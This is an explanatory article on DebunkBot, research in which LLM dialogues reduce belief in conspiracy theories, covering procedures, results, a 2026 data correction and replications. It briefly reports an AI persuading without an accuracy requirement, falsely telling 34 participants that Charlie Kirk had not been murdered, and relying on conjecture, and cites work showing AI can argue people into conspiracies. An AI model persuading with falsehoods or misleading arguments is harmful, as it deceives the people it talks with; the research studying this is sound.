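# DebunkBot: AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

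## How the DebunkBot experiment works

DebunkBot is a chatbot that tries to argue people out of a conspiracy theory by answering their reasons for believing it. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes replies to users' messages. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study misinformation and belief, developed it for experiments in early 2024. Their paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* that September, reported that one conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief in the theory under discussion by roughly 20%. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The public version now runs on Google's Gemini, according to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. The researchers have since tried the method on emerging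 theories, according to Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026).

A conspiracy theory explains an event as a secret, malevolent plot by powerful people. Some are true, such as the theory that the CIA ran a programme of mind-control experiments, which was called MK Ultra. Most of the theories participants brought to DebunkBot were more doubtful, such as claims that the moon landing was staged, that the 2020 election was stolen, or that Princess Diana was killed in a royal plot.

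### Why psychologists expected facts to fail

According to an influential line of research, people believe conspiracy theories because doing so meets a psychological need. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) sorted the motives into epistemic ones (wanting to understand and be certain), existential ones (wanting safety and control) and social ones (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). They cited experiments in which conspiracy belief rose when people felt unable to control what happened to them and fell when researchers affirmed their sense of control. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a 2023 review, lists studies that link the beliefs to intolerance of uncertainty and the need for control. Other psychologists have added the wish to feel unique as a motive.

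If a belief keeps someone feeling in control or loyal to their group, they would lose something by giving it up, so they have a motive to ignore or explain away evidence against it. Believers in a conspiracy theory can also treat any debunking as part of the cover-up. It is therefore easy to become pessimistic about changing their minds.

Douglas and colleagues, however, found little evidence that conspiracy beliefs satisfy the needs that attract people to them, and suggested that the beliefs may be "more appealing than satisfying". In several experiments, reading about conspiracies lowered people's sense of control. So the needs-based view may explain why someone takes up a theory, but it doesn't show that they will keep believing it when given good evidence against it.

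*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions did not work. Counterarguments had mixed results and occasionally strengthened the belief. In one experiment, rational counterarguments had a small effect compared with a control group (d = 0.27). This measure divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. Teaching people to think critically worked better, as did warning them before they encountered a theory, but neither is a way to persuade someone who already believes one. Costello told Bittel that most of the literature dealt with preventing people from adopting conspiracy beliefs, and much less of it with helping them abandon those beliefs.

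Costello and colleagues hypothesised instead that earlier corrections failed because they were too general. Two people may both think that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, one because of how Building 7 collapsed and the other because of who profited from the wars that followed. A standard rebuttal about the building does not address the second person's reasons. Committed believers also tend to have absorbed a lot of information about their subject, much of it wrong, and can overwhelm a sceptic who has not studied it. Rand suggested in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) that believers might never have met compelling evidence against their own version. No research team could keep a human expert on hand for every theory a participant might name, but an LLM has broad knowledge and can fit its reply to what the person wrote, which made the hypothesis testable.

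### The procedure

Costello and colleagues ran Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in two waves, in February and March. The participants were Americans from a paid online survey pool, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. They first completed a short writing task, which GPT-4 Turbo graded for coherence to screen out bots and people unwilling to write.

In Study 1, participants then rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They rated these again at the end, which let the researchers check for spillover, a change in belief in theories that the conversation had not discussed. After a distractor task, participants answered an open question: "What is a significant conspiracy theory that you find credible and compelling?" Reading the list might have suggested theories to participants, so Study 2 left it out. Study 2 also worded the open question more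 gently, explaining that some theories attribute events to secret plans and asking whether the participant found any of them credible. It disabled pasting so that participants could not paste in answers written by a chatbot.

The next page showed participants what they had written and asked for the evidence, events or experiences behind it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, called the focal conspiracy. It was a plain assertion that the participant would agree with, and it did not use the words "conspiracy theory". The participant rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). A point is one step on this scale, and a percentage is a change relative to a group's starting belief, so a fall from 80 to 64 is 16 points, or 20%.

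The researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue, in which the AI argued against the focal conspiracy. The other 40% had a control dialogue of the same form about an unrelated topic: their experiences with the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the pets dialogue, the AI argued against the participant's preference. Results did not differ significantly between the control topics, so the researchers pooled them.

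Both kinds of dialogue lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI's replies were often several hundred words long. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again. The researchers asked Study 1 participants for further ratings after 10 days and after two months. According to the counts published in 2024, about a sixth had dropped out by the first follow-up and about a third by the second, at almost the same rate in both groups.

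A short prompt instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the focal conspiracy, using simple language, and included the participant's rating. The participant's account of the evidence served as the opening message, so the AI's first reply could address it. The model had no web access and drew only on what it had learned in training. The prompt neither required it to stick to accurate claims nor made an exception for theories that happened to be true.

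Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Earlier research had generally found that people were less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI, so knowing this should, if anything, have made participants harder to persuade.

Because the chatbot mostly reacts to the believer's own reasons, it has the drawback of leaving the believer to choose what they discuss. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, tried the public version on the theory that the coronavirus leaked from a laboratory and found the replies long, general and a little evasive. Dollman got the most convincing answer only after asking outright for the single most damaging piece of evidence.

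### One conversation from start to finish

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reproduces the transcript of Respondent 32, who believed that aliens had recently appeared at a mall in Miami. The participant argued that every police officer in the city seemed to have turned up, which made no sense for a fight among unarmed teenagers, and that a video showed what looked like an alien. GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one sentence, saying that aliens had been at the mall and that the media had misreported the event as a fight between teenagers. The participant rated their belief in this summary at 78.

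The AI first acknowledged that the police response was puzzling. It said that police often send many officers to a crowded place as a precaution, and that the figure in the video could be a costume, a shadow or a doctored image. It added that a real alien visit would have drawn the attention of scientists around the world. The participant was not satisfied, and asked why the place was so brightly lit and why a photo showed police surrounding someone when nobody was arrested.

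In the second round, the AI responded to each point, saying that police use bright lights to see and to stay safe, and that they may hold someone briefly and then let them go. It also cited Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually the most likely. The participant agreed that it had perhaps been an overblown altercation. The AI's third reply mostly praised the participant's curiosity and encouraged more of it. The participant ended the conversation amazed at having changed their mind, and their second rating was 12.

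A fall of 66 points is far larger than the average, so this dialogue is a striking example rather than a typical one. The AI cited no police statement, witness or date from the Miami incident, and it couldn't look any up without web access. Instead, it offered ordinary explanations for each thing the participant found strange, which were enough to reduce this participant's belief.

### Exclusions and the control group

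Costello and colleagues excluded three groups from the analysis: people who described no genuine conspiracy theory, people who rated their theory below 50, and people who said the AI had summarised it wrongly. According to the figures published in 2024, these groups made up 20.6%, 3.5% and 3.6% of the people who completed the opening measures in Study 1. GPT-4 Turbo decided what counted as a genuine conspiracy theory. Costello checked 200 of the statements by hand and agreed with the AI fairly well.

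The criteria use answers that people gave before the dialogue began, so they should not favour either group, but they limit the findings to people who can name a theory and lean towards believing it. Phelan announced for the journal in 2026, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had not applied the criteria consistently. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their public archive, *Data from* (2024), in September 2026. It now has 748 participants in Study 1 after screening, down from 774, and 1,346 in Study 2, down from 1,553.

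Picking people for their high ratings creates a statistical trap. A rating is partly settled belief and partly accident, such as a passing mood or a careless click. Someone who usually hovers around 45 gets into the study on a day when they happen to say 55, and stays out on a day when they say 40. The second time round the accidents start afresh, and the average of the selected group drifts down even if nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When the two sets of ratings have the same average and spread, the expected second rating is

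average + correlation × (first rating − average).

Suppose the average answer is 60 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.9. People who first answer 85 will then average 60 + 0.9 × 25 = 82.5 the second time, a drop of 2.5 points without any persuasion.

The drift is probably modest here, because conspiracy belief is quite stable without intervention. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites seven monthly surveys in which it had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that individuals' beliefs did not change at all. A single rating of a freshly written sentence may well be less stable than that. Researchers can measure the drift in the control group, which went through the same selection. In the 2024 figures, belief in the control groups fell by about 1% in Study 1 and 3% in Study 2. The researchers can attribute the difference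 between the groups to the debunking dialogue.

Costello and colleagues also report a sample of 101 people from a different survey supplier, whose belief fell by 11 points from an average of 88. They present this as a replication, but everyone in it had the debunking dialogue, so there was no control group and some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The data from the public website also lack a control group. Dollman found that 61% of the visitors who finished a conversation and shared their data became less certain of their theory, while 17% became more certain. Those visitors had sought out a debunking bot, were unusually well educated and mostly leaned Democratic.

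Even with a good control group, some participants may have lowered their rating out of politeness. Unlike people in the control group, who chatted about topics like firefighters, those who had just spent eight minutes with a chatbot arguing against their theory could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. This pressure should have faded by the two-month follow-up.

### Checking the AI's claims

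The AI was instructed to persuade but not required to be accurate, so it could have won people over with falsehoods. To check, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to evaluate all 128 claims that the AI made in example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias in any.

This is good evidence that the AI was not routinely making things up, but it cannot establish an error rate for the thousands of replies that participants read. The researchers chose the conversations as representative examples, and only one fact-checker assessed them, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. Even if the 128 claims had been drawn at random, finding no false ones would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.3%. Costello and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which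 GPT-4 Turbo invented 2.5% of its claims when summarising text, but summarising a supplied document is easier than recalling the details of the Kennedy assassination.

Rating claims one at a time also misses what an argument leaves out. A speaker can mislead using only true statements, which is called paltering, so finding that 127 claims were true doesn't rule it out. The method would also have had little to check in the Miami conversation, because much of what the AI wrote was conjecture, such as that the figure might have been a shadow or that the man in the photo might have been released. Such sentences are hard to rate as true or false, and they helped lower the participant's belief to 12.

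## What the experiments found, the correction and the replications

In Study 1, belief in the focal conspiracy fell 16.8 points further after a debunking dialogue than after a control dialogue (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). These figures, and all other results given here until the account of the correction, are the ones Costello and colleagues published in 2024, before they corrected their data.

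The researchers also reported percentage falls in belief. In Study 1, belief fell by 21.4% in the debunking group and 1.0% in the control group. In Study 2, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%. If both groups start at 82, a fall of 21.4% is about 17.5 points and a fall of 1.0% is about 0.8, so the gap is close to the published 16.8. The well-known 20% figure is therefore the whole fall in the debunking groups, including any change that would have happened without the debunking. Subtracting the control group's fall leaves about 20% in Study 1 but only about 16.5% in Study 2.

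The effect sizes, 1.15 and 0.79, were very large for this field. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 273 earlier results with an average of 0.16, although much of that work tested arguments on people who did not already believe the theory. People's responses also varied a lot. In Study 1, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so nearly three quarters of the people who argued with the AI still did not lean towards thinking their theory false.

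### Lasting effects and stubborn beliefs

Two months after Study 1, average belief was almost the same as it had been just after the conversation. The estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way, so a large rebound is unlikely. Costello and colleagues still found an effect of 12.7 points when they assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their starting belief. But they counted only 14% of participants as missing, which is close to the dropout at 10 days. A third had dropped out by two months, so this check probably doesn't cover the two-month follow-up.

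Costello and colleagues sorted the theories into 12 common types and found that the dialogues produced a significant fall in belief for all but one. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 10.6 points more for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and by 11.8 points more for theories about COVID-19. People who trusted AI and institutions more tended to change their minds more.

The effect was much smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. The interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the effect may have been close to zero. Ana Stojanov of the University of Otago, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, called a smaller effect on deeply rooted beliefs predictable. Another, John Kerr, mentioned a seven-month study of Australians and New Zealanders in which some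 people moved in and out of conspiracy beliefs. If many of the American participants held their theories that loosely, the average result is weak evidence about the committed believers people usually worry about.

A good debunker should also leave true beliefs alone. About 26 participants (1.2%) had named a theory that is unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval ran from −39 to 52, which is compatible with almost any effect. Costello and colleagues also reported a difference of 20.6 points between this result and the effect on other theories, with an interval of only 8.0 to 33.1. It is hard to see how the comparison can be so much more precise than the estimate it rests on. A sample of 26 people is too small to show that the AI does not reduce belief in true theories.

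### Other beliefs and intentions

In Study 1, the debunking dialogues also reduced belief in conspiracy theories they didn't discuss. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories, excluding the one discussed, fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

That average includes many theories that participants had never believed, so their belief in those had little room to fall. For the theories they did believe at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group. Nobody had argued with the control group about any of these theories, so the fall there is probably regression to the mean, which may also account for about a third of the fall in the debunking group. The difference between the groups was 5.3 points after two months.

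In Study 2, participants said they were more willing after the debunking dialogue to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (standardised effect 0.39), and to ignore or argue with people who believed it (0.42). Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly (0.12), but the change was not statistically significant. Few had intended to protest before the dialogue, which left little room for a fall.

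### The correction

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. A few months later the journal issued an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem while editors investigate. Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026) reported the notice on 13 June. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the authors had raised the matter with the journal themselves the month before.

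They had learned that some of the published values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. Besides the inconsistent screening, they found an error in merging code that had added extraneous rows, as Phelan explained. Some of the confusion is visible in the 2024 text. Its main section reports that 20.6% of the 1,055 people in Study 1, or about 217, described no genuine conspiracy theory, while its methods section counts 157.

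Costello, Pennycook and Rand sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change, but declined to give details while the journal was reviewing the new analysis. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, also told Retraction Watch that journals should rerun authors' data and code before they publish a paper.

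On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues released the corrected data.

| | Published in 2024 | Corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 participants after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 participants after screening | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Believers in the main analyses | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Average fall in belief after debunking | about 20% | about 20% |

Study 2 lost 13% of its participants, but the average effect barely changed. The figure of 2,044 is the number of people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The authors kept their claims about the two-month follow-up, the spillover and the behavioural intentions, although the corrected analysis of protest intentions uses only the second wave of Study 2.

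The release also shows a discrepancy in how standard errors were calculated. According to the 2024 text, the main results used robust standard errors, which allow ratings to vary more in one group than in the other. The correction keeps the original code's calculation, which assumes equal variation in both groups. This affects the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects. The assumption is doubtful here, since some people in the debunking group changed their minds completely and others not at all.

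The new archive's description gives no corrected effects in points for the individual studies, and refers readers to a summary table in a separate package on Zenodo, a public repository. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) still quoted the 2024 effect sizes of 1.15 and 0.79 in November 2026. The 16.8 and 12.3 points are therefore best read as approximate, but an error large enough to overturn the finding would almost certainly have changed the 20% figure.

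### Independent replications

New experiments test the finding better than a second analysis of the same data. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth. That is encouraging, but the article gives no sample sizes or effects, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Erfurt in Germany has published its full results in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited Americans and Britons with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and analysed data from 554 of them. They expected conspiracy theories about health to be harder to shift than theories about subjects like the Kennedy assassination, because health matters more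 to people personally. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with participants for three rounds, and a second copy of the model rewrote its replies in a more human tone.

Among participants who knew that they were talking to an AI, belief fell by 7.9 points relative to the control group. About 12% of them ended below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1% in the control group. The method therefore worked for other researchers using another company's model, but the effect was about half as large as in the original studies. Ballot and colleagues note that the effect was similar to the 2024 results for deeply entrenched beliefs. Their study is also the only replication here with participants known to come from outside the United States, though only from another rich, English-speaking country.

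### Replications by the original team

Costello, Pennycook and Rand have co-written at least five follow-up papers. *Just the Facts* repeated the original treatment in two studies, with 1,290 and 903 participants. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters that people know they are talking to an AI. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, applied the method to election denial. The other two papers tested it on theories that should be especially hard to debunk.

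*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, studied 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory, for instance that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. After a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, belief fell by 13.1 points more than in the control group, a difference within the range of the 2024 studies. This happened even though these theories are centuries old and bound up with prejudice, so facts might be expected to have little effect on them. The effect was weaker for the quarter of participants who believed the theories most strongly.

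Attitudes to Jews did not improve on average. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, attitudes improved by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group, but the difference was no longer significant in a direct comparison a month later.

The effect on belief faded more than in the 2024 study. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4, then rose to 70.3 about five weeks later, so 80% of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also drifted down by then, which narrowed the gap between the groups further. The researchers estimate that about half of the immediate effect remained.

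Breaking news is also difficult because very little is known in the days after an event such as an assassination attempt, whereas a chatbot arguing about the moon landing can draw on decades of published rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed data from 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial views of the event. Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue with a version of Google's Gemini. The rest either debated cats and dogs with it or read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event.

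In the Trump experiment, belief fell by 7.0 points more in the debunking group than in the cats-and-dogs group. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 7.5 points. The debunking dialogue also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively. These effects are roughly half the size of the 2024 ones, but surprisingly large given how little information the AI had.

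To see how the AI managed it, the researchers compared its sentences with those in dialogues about older theories. In the dialogues after the Trump shooting, the share of sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower. The AI more often recommended caution while little was known, asked people what evidence would change their minds, and told them to look for credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those dialogues the AI used close to its usual tactics but put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the AI wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these were with people in the main analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results.

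The researchers then checked whether the conversations had made people more sceptical about the next event. Two months after the first Trump shooting, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. The team surveyed 270 of the original believers about the new incident. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth.

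The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, but the results were weaker. The researchers asked 872 people about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the debunking dialogue had made no detectable difference (0.5 points, with an interval of about 3 either way). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 and lost significance after adjusting for which participants had returned. The evidence that the dialogue makes people more sceptical in general, and for long, is much weaker than the evidence for its immediate effect.

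### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans paid to take online surveys. Costello and colleagues accept that this limits their findings, and call for tests in other countries, on people who don't usually take surveys, and on believers who are active in conspiracy groups. They also doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

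DebunkBot's public website drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but Dollman found that the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Unlike paid participants, they had no financial reason to read three long replies from an AI. About a third of those who finished kept their data private, and Dollman suspects that these are the people researchers would most like to study.

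The outcomes are also all answers to survey questions. Nobody observed whether participants unfollowed an account or stopped repeating the theory to their friends, and ratings and intentions may be poor guides to behaviour. Costello and colleagues can at least show that the result does not depend on the sentence the AI wrote for each participant. Among the 303 people in Study 1 whose theory closely matched one on the standard questionnaire, ratings on that questionnaire fell by 12 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. *Just the Facts* measured belief in different ways and found the effect again.

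Participants might have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. In the study of breaking events, Costello and colleagues say that earlier research found no meaningful problem of this kind in anonymous online experiments. The lasting fall in belief in the 2024 study also suggests otherwise, but the later results for the breaking events were mixed.

Rabb and colleagues tested whether people were reporting lower belief because they felt pressure to give the desired answer. They told a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it, which should have made the desired answer obvious. The debunking dialogue still lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did, so the statement accounts for about 4 of the 13 points. A single statement probably puts less pressure on people than several rounds of argument, so pressure may account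 for more than 4 points, but it would have to account for much more to explain the whole effect.

Dropout can bias the results if people who dislike being argued with are more likely to leave. In Study 1 in 2024, only 1.8% quit during the experiment, with no significant difference between the groups. But in the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, 3 quit the debate about cats and dogs, and nobody quit the list of facts. The debunking group was twice as large as each of the others, but that explains only a little of the difference in dropout.

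The researchers kept participants who dropped out in the analysis and assumed that their beliefs had not changed. They also ran a stricter check, which removes the most extreme responses from the groups that lost fewer people until the dropout rates match. The Kirk results held up under this check. In the Trump experiment, people's own stated belief still fell more than in the cats-and-dogs group, but the advantage over the list of facts became uncertain.

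## Why the conversations change minds

A conversation with DebunkBot contains more than evidence, so the fall in belief could have several causes. The simplest explanation is that the AI's facts and arguments persuade people. Participants may instead defer to a machine they consider neutral. In a *Washington Post* column quoted by Nautilus, the psychologist Annie Duke similarly suggested that the AI did so well because participants "were not interacting with a human". The friendly back-and-forth could also help by making people less defensive or wearing down their objections.

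Part of the fall in belief could even be an artefact of how the researchers measured it. Participants spelled out their evidence just before they first rated their belief, and thinking it through may have affected that rating. The sentence they rated often included some of this evidence, so someone who learned that one piece was wrong could lower their rating and still believe in the conspiracy.

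### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed these possible causes one by one. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned believers to the standard debunking dialogue or one of seven variants, all using GPT-4. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, they compared the standard dialogue with a single tailored message and a control dialogue.

| Version | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
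|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| No facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 137 | 13.8 |
| Framed as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI's persuasive aim disclosed | 132 | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| First rating comes before the question about evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
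| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Control dialogue | 203 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 after the standard dialogue. That experiment had no control group, but the 1.4-point drop in the second experiment's control group suggests how much belief would have fallen without the dialogue. Only the no-facts version did clearly worse than the standard one. Its prompt banned counterevidence, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason, though the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

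In the no-facts dialogue, the AI used stories, metaphors and sympathy. It compared one participant's theory about a UFO cover-up to childhood tales of hidden treasure, and their belief rating dropped from 85 to 10. It told another participant, who believed that the government and drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, about hard-working doctors and nurses, and their rating stayed at 100. Of the people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it after the no-facts dialogue, compared with 16.5% after the standard one.

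This result also suggests that participants weren't mainly lowering their ratings to please the researchers. The no-facts AI disagreed with people for three rounds, so they could guess the desired answer about as easily as in the standard dialogue. If wanting to please explained most of the effect, belief should have fallen by a similar amount in both. Disclosing the AI's aim made the desired answer even more obvious, but it didn't make belief fall more.

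The no-facts comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, however. The ban covered facts, sources and reasoning, which removed much of the AI's ability to respond to what people had written. When participants explained their final rating, 24% of the no-facts group complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% of the others. One wrote that it "didn't really address my questions". The AI also still used some reasoning despite the ban, as when it asked a participant to imagine a global group keeping a secret for centuries. The experiment shows that the combination of relevant facts and reasoning matters, but not which part matters most.

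The groups were also too small to rule out moderate differences between the other versions. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 to 7 points, over half the standard effect. For example, disclosing the AI's aim could have weakened the effect by as much as 6 points. On average, the six versions that kept the evidence lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the standard dialogue did, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 more. So it is unlikely that most of these features matter much, but one of them might.

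The two measurement checks count against the idea that the drop in belief is an artefact of how it was measured. Belief fell by 10.3 points when people gave their first rating before the researchers asked about their evidence. It fell by 13.3 points when the rated sentence left that evidence out, so participants lost confidence in the theory itself as well as in particular arguments for it.

### What the AI's arguments contained

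The back-and-forth seems to add little. Compared with the control dialogue, a single tailored message that readers could not reply to had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The effect did not depend on long answers either. When the AI gave shorter replies, it wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer factual claims, yet belief fell at least as much.

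The AI did not need to be warm to change minds. When the researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them, it did much less to build rapport and find common ground, but it was just as effective. The version that used no facts built as much rapport as the standard one and told many more stories, but it had little effect.

Costello and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate how heavily the AI's first message relied on each of 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Belief fell 4.9 points more for each standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings typically varied) increase in rebutting the participant's claims, and 3.2 points more for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These are only correlations, and a weakly supported theory may give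 the AI more to rebut and also be easier to abandon.

Facts alone may not explain why the conversations reduce belief. The researchers used LLMs to extract about 58,000 claims from the two experiments and sort them by type. Belief did not fall significantly more in conversations with a larger share of specific, checkable facts. It did fall more in those with a larger share of logical inferences, by 1.5 points for every additional 10 percentage points. A typical inference was that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for over 50 years if the moon landing was fake. Belief fell less in conversations with a larger share of moral and political claims.

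A good argument seems to matter more than having many facts. That would help explain why Costello and colleagues found an effect even in the days after the Trump and Kirk shootings.

Participants gave similar reasons. Among those who explained their rating, about 35% of people outside the no-facts group mentioned evidence, facts or logic as a strength of the AI, compared with 5% of people in it. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds.

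If evidence drives the effect, false theories should also lose more support than true ones. The researchers used a web-searching AI to judge each theory, and it labelled about 70% of those in the first experiment false or mostly false. After the standard dialogue, belief in these theories fell by about 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all theories. Belief rose by 0.6 points among the 17 people with theories about MK Ultra, though that group is tiny and has no control. The pattern is encouraging, but people who respond to arguments can still be persuaded of false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories.

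### Whether people defer to the AI

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect depends on who people think they are talking to. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but everyone had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. Of the 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or an expert made no significant difference to either drop, and neither did giving the AI a more human style.

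Many participants may not have believed the label. Only 45% of the expert group later wrote about their partner in a way that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5% vs. 42.7%), although the result held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds. Experts also have authority, so if people defer to AI, they may defer to experts just as much, and the two groups would look alike.

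Ballot and colleagues used less authoritative labels in their study of COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They told some participants that Claude was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Their belief fell by 13.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

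The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been more trusting in general. To explain the difference, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health matters and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Neither study supports the idea that DebunkBot works because people defer to AI.

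People's views of the AI still matter somewhat. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The correction was 28% less effective when participants first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party.

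The disclosure test in *Just the Facts* was gentler. Participants learned that the AI would try to persuade them, but the same instructions called it "neutral and non-judgmental". The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if people thought the AI was biased.

Tone may matter for similar reasons. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about experiments, not yet written up, in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending one was somewhat less effective when people knew they were talking to an AI. When they thought they were talking to an expert, condescension did not reduce the effect, but it made them less interested in talking to the expert. Rand gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these results.

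Trust in AI seems to strengthen the debunking dialogue's effect, but people who distrust AI still respond to it. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment in *Just the Facts* with the two from 2024, a total of 2,594 people. The dialogue lowered belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, and by 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. The difference was not significant in the newer experiment alone.

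### Who responds to the evidence

If the dialogues work by supplying evidence, people who think beliefs should follow the evidence ought to change their minds more. Psychologists call this disposition actively open-minded thinking. In data from 623 participants in the first 2024 experiment, the effect was 19.8 points among people high in open-minded thinking and 12.3 among those low in it. But the researchers measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds. Open-mindedness scores were almost the same in the debunking and control groups, which makes this less likely.

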